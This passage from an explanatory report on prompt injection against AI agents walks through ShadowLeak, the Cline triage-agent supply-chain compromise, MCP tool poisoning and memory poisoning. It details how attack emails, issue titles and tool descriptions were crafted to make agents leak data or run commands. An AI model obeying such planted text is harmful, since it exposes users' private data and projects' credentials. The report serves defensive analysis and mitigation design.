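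*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 14 reports of data-stealing attacks that came before EchoLeak, starting in April 2023, on products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and others. Reddy and Gujral (2025) therefore go too far in their case study when they call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to take data from an AI system in commercial use. Aim makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious source, or could take only limited data.

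### The attack on deep research

ChatGPT's deep research mode is an agent that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources on a topic and then writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. In *ShadowLeak*, Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly of the security company Radware report that a single email could make the agent leak what it read in a user's Gmail.

In one test, the user asked for deep research on the day's emails and told the agent to check every source that might help with "my new employee process". The mailbox held a message from the HR department with an employee's name and home address, and an email from the attacker that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring. Among routine chores, the attacker's email included a request to look the employee up on an official-sounding website. The agent took the name and home address from the HR message and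 opened the attacker's site with both in the URL.

Radware's early, blunter attempts failed because the agent recognised them as malicious. The researchers then revised the email several times, guided partly by the reasoning the agent displayed as it worked. They found it fairly easy to convince the model that the task was legitimate, but much harder to get it to open an unfamiliar address. The successful versions used a con artist's methods, such as claiming authority and warning what would happen if the task went unfinished.

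In EchoLeak the data left through the user's browser, but here it left from OpenAI's servers, where security software on an employer's network couldn't detect it. Radware also noted that ChatGPT restricted which addresses it would display images from, but found no comparable restriction on which addresses deep research could open.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and confirmed the fix on 3 September. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes harm the flaw could have caused but reports no actual theft.

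In March 2026 OpenAI published part of an email that matches Radware's, and credited outside researchers. OpenAI reported that the email had worked in 50% of tests with the request about the new employee process. Radware had reported that its final version worked every time. Neither company says how many attempts it made, and the two companies may not have tested the same email, since Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable version a day after the first report.

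The 50% figure applies only to that one request, which suited the attacker well. The user had asked the agent to read everything relevant to new employees, so looking up a new employee could seem like part of the task. A user who asked only for the time of a meeting would have given the agent less reason to look one up.

### Why filters miss ordinary office mail

A filter that looks for suspicious commands finds little in emails like these. Ravia explains that Aim's message never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot, and that a person could easily read its instructions as meant for them. OpenAI says that "AI firewalling", in which a separate system sorts incoming text into attacks and normal input, usually misses fully developed attacks. It compares detecting such attacks to detecting a lie, often without the facts needed to check it.

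As with Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails, the wording alone isn't enough to tell whether a request is malicious. A request to send Thursday's guest list to a caterer could come from a colleague or a thief, and a filter that blocked all such requests would make the assistant useless for much of what people do by email.

Filters can still catch many attacks. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that a dedicated detector caught every version of a set of reworded data-stealing attacks and raised no false alarms. Small changes in wording made a large difference, both in the attacks and in the confidentiality rules given to the agent. An agent holding a secret leaked it in 31.9% of cases under one rule, but the leaks stopped when the rule forbade disclosure "in any form". The rate rose to 48.8% when the rule listed forbidden behaviours without that phrase.

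Willison distrusts products advertised as stopping 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". If a filter catches each of 20 differently worded emails with a probability of 95%, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

The attacker has to pay only for another email.

### Willison's three conditions

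Five days after the disclosure of EchoLeak, Willison published his essay on the "lethal trifecta", his name for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If any one of them is missing, an attacker who completely fools the model still can't get the data.

Both 2025 attacks met all three conditions. The private data and the attacker's message were in the same mailbox, or at least within reach of the same search. The data left through an image in Copilot's case and a web request in ChatGPT's. Willison observes that companies usually repair such flaws by blocking the route the data takes, which prevents the theft but leaves the model just as vulnerable to strangers' instructions.

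The table applies the conditions to the mail assistant, with one extra tool for opening links in messages.

| Tool | Conditions it supplies | What the user loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch new mail | Private data and untrusted content | The assistant can't see meeting requests |
| Search older mail | Private data, and any stranger's message still in the mailbox | Replies that take earlier conversations into account |
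| Read the calendar | Private data, and untrusted content if outsiders can send invitations | The assistant can't tell when she is free |
| Edit the calendar | A way out, if an entry can invite outsiders | She enters each meeting herself |
| Send mail | A way out | She sends each reply herself |
| Open links | Untrusted content and a way out | The assistant can't read a linked agenda |

A mailbox contains both private messages and messages from strangers, so almost any mail assistant meets two of the conditions from the start. One tool for sending mail or opening links is enough to meet the third.

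A list of an agent's tools can also omit a way for data to leave. Copilot had no tool for sending email, so a developer checking its tools might have concluded that it met only two of the conditions. It met the third because the browser loaded images automatically. Applying Willison's test properly requires checking what the surrounding software does with the agent's output as well as what the agent can do.

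### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

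"Changing state" means changing something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. If an agent needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does.

Meta also uses an email assistant as its example of the rule. Removing A means processing only messages from trusted senders. The assistant then ignores a meeting request from a new client, and it remains exposed if a trusted colleague forwards a stranger's message. Removing B means keeping the assistant away from sensitive data, as in a test environment, which doesn't help someone who wants her own mail handled. The remaining option is to restrict C, so that the assistant may write only to trusted recipients or must show the user each draft before sending it.

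Asking users to approve drafts helps only if they read them. In August 2026 Willison reported on an Anthropic test in which 1,053 paid testers used its programming agent, which asked permission before certain actions. Partway through, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of these commands. People who must approve every step an agent takes soon stop looking closely, and Meta warns of users who confirm blindly. A mail assistant that asked only about unfamiliar recipients might get more careful answers.

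The rule allows an agent to change its properties during a session. An agent might search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any private files. The loss has to be permanent, because whatever the agent read on the web stays in its context.

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed Meta's rule because his own three conditions deal only with stolen data. Meta's property C also covers an attacker who gets an assistant to delete the user's mail, which requires no way to send anything out. A comment on the post preserves his later criticism that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent without private data can still do harm. For example, a misled web agent could fill the restaurant's booking form with false reservations.

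Meta says following its Agents Rule of Two doesn't protect against every threat. An assistant that can only process untrusted messages and access sensitive systems or private data can still give its user a false summary of a message, and the user may act on it.

### Treating an agent like an employee

OpenAI argues, drawing on the deep research attack, that the most effective prompt injections now resemble social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person into giving away information or access. Companies don't expect their staff to see through every lie, so they limit what a deceived employee can do. OpenAI recommends putting an agent under the same controls as a human in its position.

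One example is a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will falsely claim that a parcel never arrived, and the worker will sometimes believe them. The company gives the worker rules, but it also uses software to cap refunds and flag suspicious messages. If an AI agent doing this job receives 10,000 false claims and accepts 1% of them, a limit of $50 per refund means the company loses at most $5,000. With a limit of $5,000, it could lose $500,000, even though the agent is no easier to fool.

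OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid login may let an agent into a system without determining what it is allowed to do there. A mail assistant may have access to ten years of messages because its user does, but a request to book three meetings doesn't authorise it to send any of those messages to a stranger.

Limits on refunds work better than limits on data, because a company can absorb a small false refund, but a single leaked password may be all an attacker needs. OpenAI therefore tries to protect private data at the point where an agent would send it. It says agents shouldn't transmit potentially sensitive information silently or without appropriate safeguards.

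### OpenAI's check on outgoing links

Most attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows of try to get the assistant to send secret information from a conversation to someone else. OpenAI says most of these fail because the model refuses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains Safe Url, the mechanism the company built for the rest.

A developer might try to stop web addresses from carrying private data out by letting the agent visit only well-known sites, but many of those sites can redirect visitors elsewhere. EchoLeak exploited a similar weakness, in which an approved Microsoft service fetched an address outside the approved list. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, which users learn to click through.

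OpenAI instead checks the exact address. It keeps an index of pages found by a crawler, a program that explores the web, without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically. If it isn't, the agent must try another source, or the user sees a warning and decides. A news article would normally pass. An address containing a new employee's details would fail unless it was already public, because the attacker's email led the agent to create it during the conversation. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to searches and page visits in deep research and to its Atlas browser.

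The check covers only what a web address contains. OpenAI says the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or stop a page from misleading the agent. It also wouldn't stop our mail assistant from writing a reply to an attacker, though OpenAI says it often designs its agents to ask before sending an email.

An agent can also reveal information through its choice among existing links. In Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, described earlier, a website got the agent to spell out personal details by following links letter by letter. Anthropic blocked this by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. OpenAI is right to say only that addresses already known to be public are "much less likely" to contain a user's private data.

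### Repeated attacks and identical copies

The comparison with employees has limits. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* argues that people have defences that models lack. A drive-through worker learns from experience whom to trust, follows the employer's procedures, and stops to ask the boss when something feels wrong. The essay calls current models "far more gullible than people". It also concedes that people fall for elaborate deceptions, as when fast-food managers obeyed a caller pretending to be a police officer.

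Attackers can also practise on an agent before they target a victim. They can open an account with the same product, try hundreds of emails on it, and send the victim only the one that worked. Practising on an employee is riskier because one failed attempt may alert the whole office. Radware refined its email by trying it on the agent. *The Attacker Moves Second* also tested the 12 defences against about 500 human attackers, who competed for a share of $20,000 and between them defeated every defence.

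An attack that works half the time will probably succeed if the attacker keeps repeating it. If a user made Radware's request on five mornings, a new attack email arrived each time, and each email had an independent 50% chance of working, the attacker would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.5^5$).

An email that works against one customer can also work against many others, because they share the same product. Ravia writes that no setting available to administrators would have prevented EchoLeak, so organisations that used Copilot were probably all at risk. A hijacked assistant may also spread an attack. In July 2026 Willison described how Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document. Copilot could copy those instructions into new documents, each of which could then spread them further. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication but had no fix for the whole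 class of attack. A refund limit designed for one employee therefore isn't enough for thousands of copies of an agent, and a company also needs a limit on their combined payouts.

Identical copies help defenders too. Microsoft fixed Copilot for every customer at once, whereas no training course can make every employee immune to a new scam overnight. Defenders can also practise, and *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) describes an AI attacker that OpenAI trained to test its own browser agent. The attacker tries an attack in simulation, observes the response and refines the attempt. It has found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed.

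OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human, but says that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. Recent results lend this some support. Claude Opus 4.6 withstood thousands of hostile emails in Irarrázaval's contest, and Anthropic's automatic check caught dangerous commands far more often than the human testers did. But as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, a more intelligent model still can't verify a claim without access to the facts. The protection around a model can also matter. In *The Framing Gap*, ChatGPT resisted all 48 valid attempts, while a model that developers can build into their own products leaked data in up to 100% of cases. The tests couldn't show which part of ChatGPT made the difference.

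## The Cline incident: from a public bug report to a tampered software release

The two mail attacks of 2025 were demonstrations by researchers. In February 2026 an unknown person carried out a real attack, publishing an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular programming agent. That version installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of people who downloaded it. The attacker probably got in through a third agent, which Cline's developers had set up to sort bug reports that anyone could submit.

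### How software projects build and publish releases

Cline's developers keep its code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software. Anyone with a free account can open an "issue" there, a public post that reports a bug or requests a feature. Popular projects receive more issues than their maintainers can answer quickly, so sorting them (triage) is an obvious job for an agent.

GitHub can also run programs for a project automatically, through a service called GitHub Actions. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. An event, such as a new issue or a set time of night, starts a workflow, a list of steps that the maintainers have written in a file. A machine called a runner carries out the steps. One workflow may test new code while another builds a release and sends it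 to users. Traditionally the steps were fixed commands, but a step can now hand a task to an agent. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 count of about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's agent for GitHub Actions.

Most programs depend on components written by other people. Downloading them for every run takes time, so a cache keeps copies for later runs to reuse. On GitHub, all workflows that run on a project's main branch share one cache, including workflows whose developers never chose to use it.

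A publishing token is a secret string that lets its holder release new versions of a program through a software registry, such as npm for JavaScript. Anyone who steals a copy can do the same until someone revokes the token.

### The sequence of events

Cline's maintainers added the triage agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, on 21 December 2025. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the weakness within days and reported it privately on 1 January 2026, through GitHub and by email. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) lists three more attempts to reach the company, including a message to its chief executive. Khan got no substantive reply and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of publication.

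The company also began replacing its publishing tokens that day. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, this worked for the two stores that distribute its extension for the VS Code editor. For npm, which distributes its command-line program, someone deleted the wrong token. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one.

On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have Cline credentials that still worked. He forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every old token. The post-mortem leaves out this warning, but the company conceded in a later letter to Khan that he had been right and that it should have investigated more carefully.

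At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program, with an added instruction to install OpenClaw. StepSecurity, a firm that monitors npm, detected the release 14 minutes later, according to its report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline published a clean version at 11:23. It marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30, according to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026).

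StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline's program normally had about 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours, so the tampered version seems to have spread at the usual rate. The number of people affected may be smaller, since automated systems also download packages.

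### Which permission each step used

Khan described a chain in which each step relied on a different permission:

1. **Anyone could write to the agent.** The workflow started whenever any GitHub user opened an issue, and it pasted the issue's title into the agent's prompt beside the maintainers' own instructions.
2. **The agent could run commands.** Khan tested a copy of the project with titles that presented installing a package as a routine step before triage. Installing a package can run code supplied by its author, so the agent had no opportunity to inspect that code first. The agent complied in every attempt.
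3. **The triage workflow could write to the shared cache.** Cline had otherwise restricted this workflow, which couldn't change the project's code or read its publishing tokens. But an attacker running commands there could replace files in the cache.
4. **The nightly release workflow trusted the cache.** Every night it built a test version of Cline from the cached files. If an attacker had replaced those files, their code would run in a workflow that could read the publishing tokens.
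5. **The test tokens could publish full releases.** The VS Code stores tie a token to a publisher, and npm ties it to a package. Cline used the same publisher and the same package for its test versions and its full releases.

Only the first two steps involved a language model. Putting the bug report's title in the same message as the maintainers' request probably made the attack easier. Labelling the title as tool output would have given it lower priority.

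### Whether the bug report was the way in

The accounts differ on how certain this chain is. Cline explains how an attacker could have obtained the token through the triage agent, but does not state outright that someone did. The incident database qualifies its account with the word "reportedly". Khan wrote that the entry point was unclear, though the triage agent was the most obvious one. He had noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February, which suggested that someone had tampered with the cache.

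Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found more direct evidence in a public archive of GitHub activity. He recovered a deleted issue that someone had opened in Cline's repository early on 28 January, with an attack in its title. Its author closed it about five minutes later and retitled it "user error". The attack closely resembled tests that Khan had run in his public copy of the project. Someone seems to have found those tests and used the method while Khan was still waiting for Cline to reply.

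A day earlier, the same account had targeted a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic, which had invited bug hunters to look for flaws there. Bargury therefore concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter. His timeline fits the cache failures and the anonymous email, but it does not prove that the same person published the release three weeks later, since someone else could have obtained the token.

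Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) opens by describing the release as an attack that exploited the flaw eight days after Khan made it public. But Cline had removed the triage agent by then, so anyone who stole the token this way must have done so earlier. If Bargury is right, Khan's public tests helped the attacker, while his published report led Cline to fix the flaw.

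### What was old and what was new

Most of the chain would have been familiar to someone who secures build systems. Snyk compares it to an attack on the software maker Ultralytics in December 2024, in which attackers exploited an unsafe workflow to put code into the build and publish malicious packages. The attack on Cline differed in that it began with a sentence instead of code. Khan and Cline both say that the individual techniques are old but that combining them is dangerous.

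Even turning a public post into a command is not entirely new. Some workflows paste the text of an issue directly into a script, which lets an attacker run commands by writing them in the issue. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 such posts to 61 repositories, most of them made within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. Radware, the firm that investigated the posts, found evidence that the commands had run in only two cases. The account that attacked Cline had tried something similar on New Relic by putting a command in the name of a branch (a separate line of work on a project's code).

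Programmers can fix that flaw much as they fix SQL injection, by passing the text to the script as a value. This fix doesn't protect a triage agent because, as Wang and colleagues note, an attack on an agent works through the text's meaning.

If Cline had instead used a simple, correctly written script to add labels based on keywords in titles, no title could have made it install a package. This would be true even if the script had the same permissions, shared cache and public access, because nothing in its code would install packages. The agent's permissions were dangerous because it could choose its own commands after reading text written by a stranger. In its post-mortem, Cline called this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning access to the command line.

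### Whether it was only misconfiguration

Cline chose to give the agent those permissions, so one could still blame the whole incident on misconfiguration. To test that claim fairly, one can ask whether a single change to the settings would have prevented the tampered release and still let the agent sort issues.

| Single change | Effect on the attack | Effect on the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's command line and file-writing tools | Breaks the chain at step 2 | It can still sort and answer issues, but can't run code to reproduce a bug |
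| Run the agent only for trusted accounts | Keeps strangers out | It no longer handles most public issues |
| Have a maintainer approve each run | Prevents attacks that the maintainer recognises | Every issue waits for a person |
| Label the title as untrusted data | Lowers the chance of success | None |
| Keep the cache out of release workflows | Breaks the chain at step 4 | None, though releases take longer to build |
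| Use a separate publisher and package for test versions | Protects full releases, but not the people who use test versions | None |
| Revoke the right token on 9 February | Prevents the release of 17 February | None, since Cline had already removed the agent |

Khan and Snyk recommend removing unnecessary tools and keeping the cache out of release workflows. Either change, made in advance, would have blocked this route to the token while leaving the agent able to sort issues. The tampered release can therefore be blamed on misconfiguration.

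It doesn't hold for everything an attacker could do. With the cache change alone, a stranger could still have run commands in the triage workflow and stolen the key that Cline used to pay for Claude. Without a command line, the agent could still have mislabelled a serious bug or posted a false answer, because labelling and answering were its job. Requiring approval for each run isn't a complete fix either, because, as Isbarov and colleagues point out, refusing approval withholds the service from the contributor, while granting it makes the attack possible again.

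Cline's mistake was also common. Wang and colleagues analysed 13,392 workflows that used AI and confirmed 496 cases that an outsider could exploit under the study's assumptions. One came from the issue labeller for OpenAI's Codex. Of the 1,033 ready-made AI components they examined for such workflows, only 21 offered an explicit way to control who could start them. With so many teams making the same error, safer defaults would probably do more good than blaming each team.

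### The damage and the repairs

Cline compared the tampered package with the previous version and found that the program itself was identical. It checked every release since 21 December across its distribution channels and found no other unauthorised version. It also said that nobody had accessed user data. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations on the day of the tampered release.

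The official advisory rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Bargury objects that "this is as high as it gets", since the attacker could publish software under Cline's name. The advisory's rating reflects what version 2.3.0 did to the people who installed it, while Bargury is concerned with what the attacker could have put in it. Cline's extension had more than five million installs, and a malicious update could have reached many of those users automatically. The sender of the anonymous email to Khan also claimed to have a working token for one of the extension's two stores, although Cline says it had already replaced that token.

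OpenClaw was not entirely harmless either, because it can run commands, read files and browse the web. Snyk, a business partner of Cline, quotes the security researcher Yuval Zacharia on what would follow if the attacker could send it prompts: "The agent is the implant, and plain text is the protocol." Snyk does not report that the attacker did this.

Cline has not restored the triage agent. It says any future automation will only read data and will have no command-line access. Its workflows that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache, and staff now check that revoked tokens no longer work. For npm, Cline replaced long-lived tokens with OIDC, in which GitHub confirms the identity of the particular workflow run. Each release also includes a signed record of the source code and the run that produced it.

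Cline's change to OIDC may be less new than its account implies. In *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, Endor Labs infers from the package's records that Cline already had a trusted publishing process, which the attacker bypassed with a long-lived token. A safer publishing method gives little protection while the old one still works. Attackers also look for the newer credentials, and CPO Magazine lists OIDC tokens among the targets of Megalodon, a campaign against GitHub projects in May 2026. Short-lived credentials would have made it much harder to steal access in January and use it in February. However, an attacker running code during a release might still misuse them immediately, so keeping the cache out of the release workflow still matters.

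### Later attacks through public repositories

In July 2026 the security company Noma disclosed a flaw in GitHub's system for running agents. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes how a stranger could open an issue in an organisation's public repository and get an agent to reveal data from its private ones. The agent had read access across the organisation and could post public comments, so it met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. The attack needed only reading and commenting, so removing the agent's command line would not have prevented it. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, reports no confirmed use of the flaw outside the demonstration.

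Isbarov and colleagues tested attacks in real GitHub workflows, using temporary repositories. They ran 11 scenarios against agents from four providers, and every provider was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The worst cases involved the configuration files where maintainers write standing instructions for an agent. An outsider could include such a file in a proposed code change, and the agent reviewing the change would load it as if the maintainers had written it. Trusting a file before anyone has accepted it is an old error, but here it had a new consequence because the agent followed the file's text as instructions. Loading only the accepted version of the file would prevent this attack.

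Isbarov and colleagues compared the results of 69 attacks on the real workflows with the predictions of three simulated tests. Fourteen attacks worked, but the best simulation predicted only four of them, and the other two predicted none. The simulations left out details such as where GitHub stores a credential on the runner. A developer who tests only the model's responses can therefore miss the flaws that determine whether an attack does damage.

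Some recent flaws in coding agents involve no prompt injection. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports one in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that affected plugins pinned to an exact version. Pinning should guarantee that the user keeps getting the same code, but the owner of a plugin's repository could replace it with malicious code without the user clicking anything. A programmer can fix this by making the agent verify what it has downloaded.

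Attacks like the one that probably hit Cline seem rare so far. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments for text that people can't see but agents can read, and found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. The true number is higher because the search left out attacks written in visible text, such as the issue title used against Cline.

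Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted agents that maintainers used for triage, code review or builds. In nine, the attacker named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which suggests that they had studied the workflow. The most common goal, in 19 cases, was to steal secrets such as access tokens. Another eight attacks were meant to make an agent give a false verdict, such as marking an issue as already checked.

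Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks against five recent models, using simulated tools. Four never carried out an attacker's instruction, while the smallest and fastest did so in eight cases. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the test provides little evidence of what repeated attempts would achieve. The smallest model's failures still matter, because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, fast model. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 cases, which stopped the attacks but left the issues unsorted.

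Removing the hidden text before the models read it stopped all eight successful attacks. But many projects use hidden text to coordinate their own agents, and removing all of it would delete those messages too. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend removing only text hidden by outsiders. They also advise maintainers to limit an agent that reads issues to the secrets and write access it needs, and never to open a security gate on its verdict alone. When they checked on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, some in issues that maintainers had closed.

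## Poisoned tool descriptions and stored memory

In the earlier cases, an attacker's text reached an agent through an email or a bug report. It can also come with a tool that the user installs. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how the security researchers Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer made an agent leak its user's WhatsApp messages by connecting it to a second tool, which offered a fact of the day. The malicious instructions were in that tool's description, so the attack worked without the agent ever using the tool.

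### How the Model Context Protocol connects tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools. It lets a developer write one program, called a server, that connects a service such as WhatsApp to any application that supports the protocol. Otherwise, developers would have to connect each assistant to WhatsApp separately.

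The application requests a list of tools from each server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language, and the values the tool needs, such as a recipient and a message. The application puts all of this into the model's context, because the model otherwise has no information about what the tools do.

A tool's description is part of the input that determines an agent's next action, whereas an ordinary function's description has no effect when the program runs. Whoever runs the tool's server writes the description, and it is usually in the context before the user types anything.

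A week before the WhatsApp demonstration, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) had named this kind of attack "tool poisoning". Willison discussed an example in which a tool for adding two numbers also took a third value. Its description included an instruction for the model to fill that value with the contents of a private file, which the tool's code then sent to an outside server. Unlike the WhatsApp attack, this one worked only if the agent called the malicious tool.

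### The WhatsApp demonstration

Beurer-Kellner and Fischer connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to two servers. One was trusted and could list the user's WhatsApp chats and send messages. The attacker controlled the other, which at first described its daily-fact tool truthfully. After the user had approved the tool, the server restarted and supplied a new description containing instructions for using WhatsApp. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, the agent sent it to the attacker's number, along with the chat history it had already loaded.

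The user had two chances to stop this. The first was when they approved the daily-fact tool, but its description was still harmless then, and the application didn't notify users of later changes. The second was when Cursor asked for confirmation before sending the message. The confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number and a short greeting, but the stolen chats were further to the right, out of view. A careful user could have scrolled across and found them.

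WhatsApp's encryption didn't help because it protects messages in transit between devices, and the agent read them after decryption, as the user does. Invariant Labs also points out that isolating the attacker's server from the rest of the computer would have made no difference. The server's code only supplied a description, and the agent carried out the attack with the trusted tool.

In a second experiment, which needed no malicious server, the attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message. The agent read it when listing the chats and then leaked the user's contacts. This attack was slightly harder, and Invariant Labs had to adapt the text to the format in which the tool returned messages. The researchers suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, which would fit the ranking of instructions that OpenAI trains into its models. If so, an attack is more likely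 to succeed through a poisoned tool description than through a poisoned email. Invariant Labs gives no success rate for either experiment, and today's models may well resist the same text.

### How connections multiply

The WhatsApp server could both bring in strangers' text and send messages out, so it was a source and a sink at once. Suppose the mail assistant has three sources (incoming mail, shared documents and web pages) and two sinks (sending mail and editing the calendar), and so six possible routes, as before. Connecting WhatsApp makes it four by three, or twelve:

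| Untrusted text from | Send mail | Edit the calendar | Send a WhatsApp message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | Existing | Existing | New |
| Shared documents | Existing | Existing | New |
| Web pages | Existing | Existing | New |
| WhatsApp messages | New | New | New |

With $m$ sources and $n$ sinks, a tool that is both adds $m + n + 1$ routes:

$$(m+1)(n+1) = mn + m + n + 1$$

The final 1 is the route from the new tool back to itself, which Invariant's second experiment used. The daily-fact tool would add a fifth row to the table and bring the total to fifteen, because its description is untrusted text even if the agent never calls it.

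The count is only an upper limit on the number of routes. It leaves out permissions, which may close a route altogether, as when the calendar tool can't invite outsiders. It also leaves out how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it would do. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, group chat messages succeeded every time while other channels rarely did, yet each would count as one source. A better measure is the expected loss,

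$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{ij}\, d_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that text from source $i$ triggers sink $j$ in a given month, and $d_{ij}$ is the damage if it does.

Suppose each of the six original routes has a one in 1,000 chance of being exploited each month, at a cost of $100. The expected loss is $0.60 a month. WhatsApp adds five more routes like these, and one from WhatsApp to WhatsApp with a one in 100 chance and a cost of $10,000. This doubles the number of routes but raises the expected loss to $101.10. If the assistant may send WhatsApp messages only to its own user, the routes in the last column of the table add almost nothing, and the expected loss falls to about $0.80. Nobody knows these probabilities well, but counting the routes still helps developers find ones they have overlooked.

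### Text that outlasts the session

Many assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next, so that a user doesn't have to repeat her working hours or her colleagues' names. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test suite from November, describes this as a memory that can change after every session. If $M_s$ is the memory after session $s$ and $x_s$ is the user's request in that session, then the assistant begins the session with the text

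$$c_s = \rho(M_{s-1}, x_s)$$

where $\rho$ stands for the system's way of retrieving what seems relevant. A web page that the assistant reads in session 3 can leave a note in $M_3$, and the assistant may retrieve that note in session 40. The attacker need not be involved by then, and the page may no longer exist.

For example, a stranger's email might lead the mail assistant to save a new address for the user's accountant in its memory. A month later, the user asks the assistant to send the accountant her tax documents. Her request is genuine, and a filter on incoming mail would have nothing to catch that day. Deleting the stranger's email wouldn't remove the saved address.

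*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested this kind of attack, which it calls "sleeper memory poisoning". The researchers gave assistants outside content designed to make them store an invented fact about the user, which the assistants could retrieve and use in a later session. The same attack texts worked on several models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and across different ways of managing memory. Adding protective instructions to the prompt helped some models more than others and did not reliably stop attacks adapted to those instructions.

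The study also tested whether an attack leaves traces inside the model. A probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, scored 0.93 to 0.99 at separating attacked inputs from clean ones, where 0.5 is guessing. After the researchers aligned the internal activity of two models, a probe trained on one scored 0.74 to 0.85 on the other, close to the 0.77 to 0.88 of probes trained on the second model itself. When they matched the models in a simpler way, the probe did no better than guessing. In every vulnerable model, the planted text also drew more of the model's attention in successful attacks than in failed ones.

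Scores like these may overstate how well the probe would work in use. If its readings for clean and attacked inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.99 means the probe can catch 95% of attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of clean inputs. If one document in 10,000 is poisoned, the probe would raise about 500 false alarms for each real attack. A developer could still use it to decide which notes need a second check before the assistant saves them.

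A memory attack has to get through more steps than an ordinary injection. The assistant must store the note, retrieve it later and act on it. Let $w$ be the chance that it stores the note, $r$ the chance that it retrieves the note in a given session, and $f$ the chance that it then acts on it. If sessions are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ sessions is

$$P = w\,\bigl[1 - (1 - rf)^n\bigr]$$

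With $w = 0.5$, $r = 0.1$ and $f = 0.2$, the attack has a 1% chance of working in the next session but a 32% chance of working at least once in the next fifty. The attacker sends only one message, and each new session the user starts gives the attack another chance to work.

An assistant that saves more and retrieves more often has a higher $w$ and $r$. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that both behaviours improve performance on long tasks, so developers who reduce them lose some of that benefit. It also finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

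Some published success rates measure only the first step of an attack, getting text into the agent's memory. Chu cites MINJA, an attack presented in 2025 that did this 98.2% of the time just by sending the agent queries. But *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that such attacks assume direct access to the agent, which for a personal assistant would mean having the user's login. A stranger normally has to plant the text in something the assistant reads. In April 2026 Chu found no benchmark that tested attacks lasting across sessions. *MemoryDojo* has since begun to test them by running tasks in order with a shared memory.

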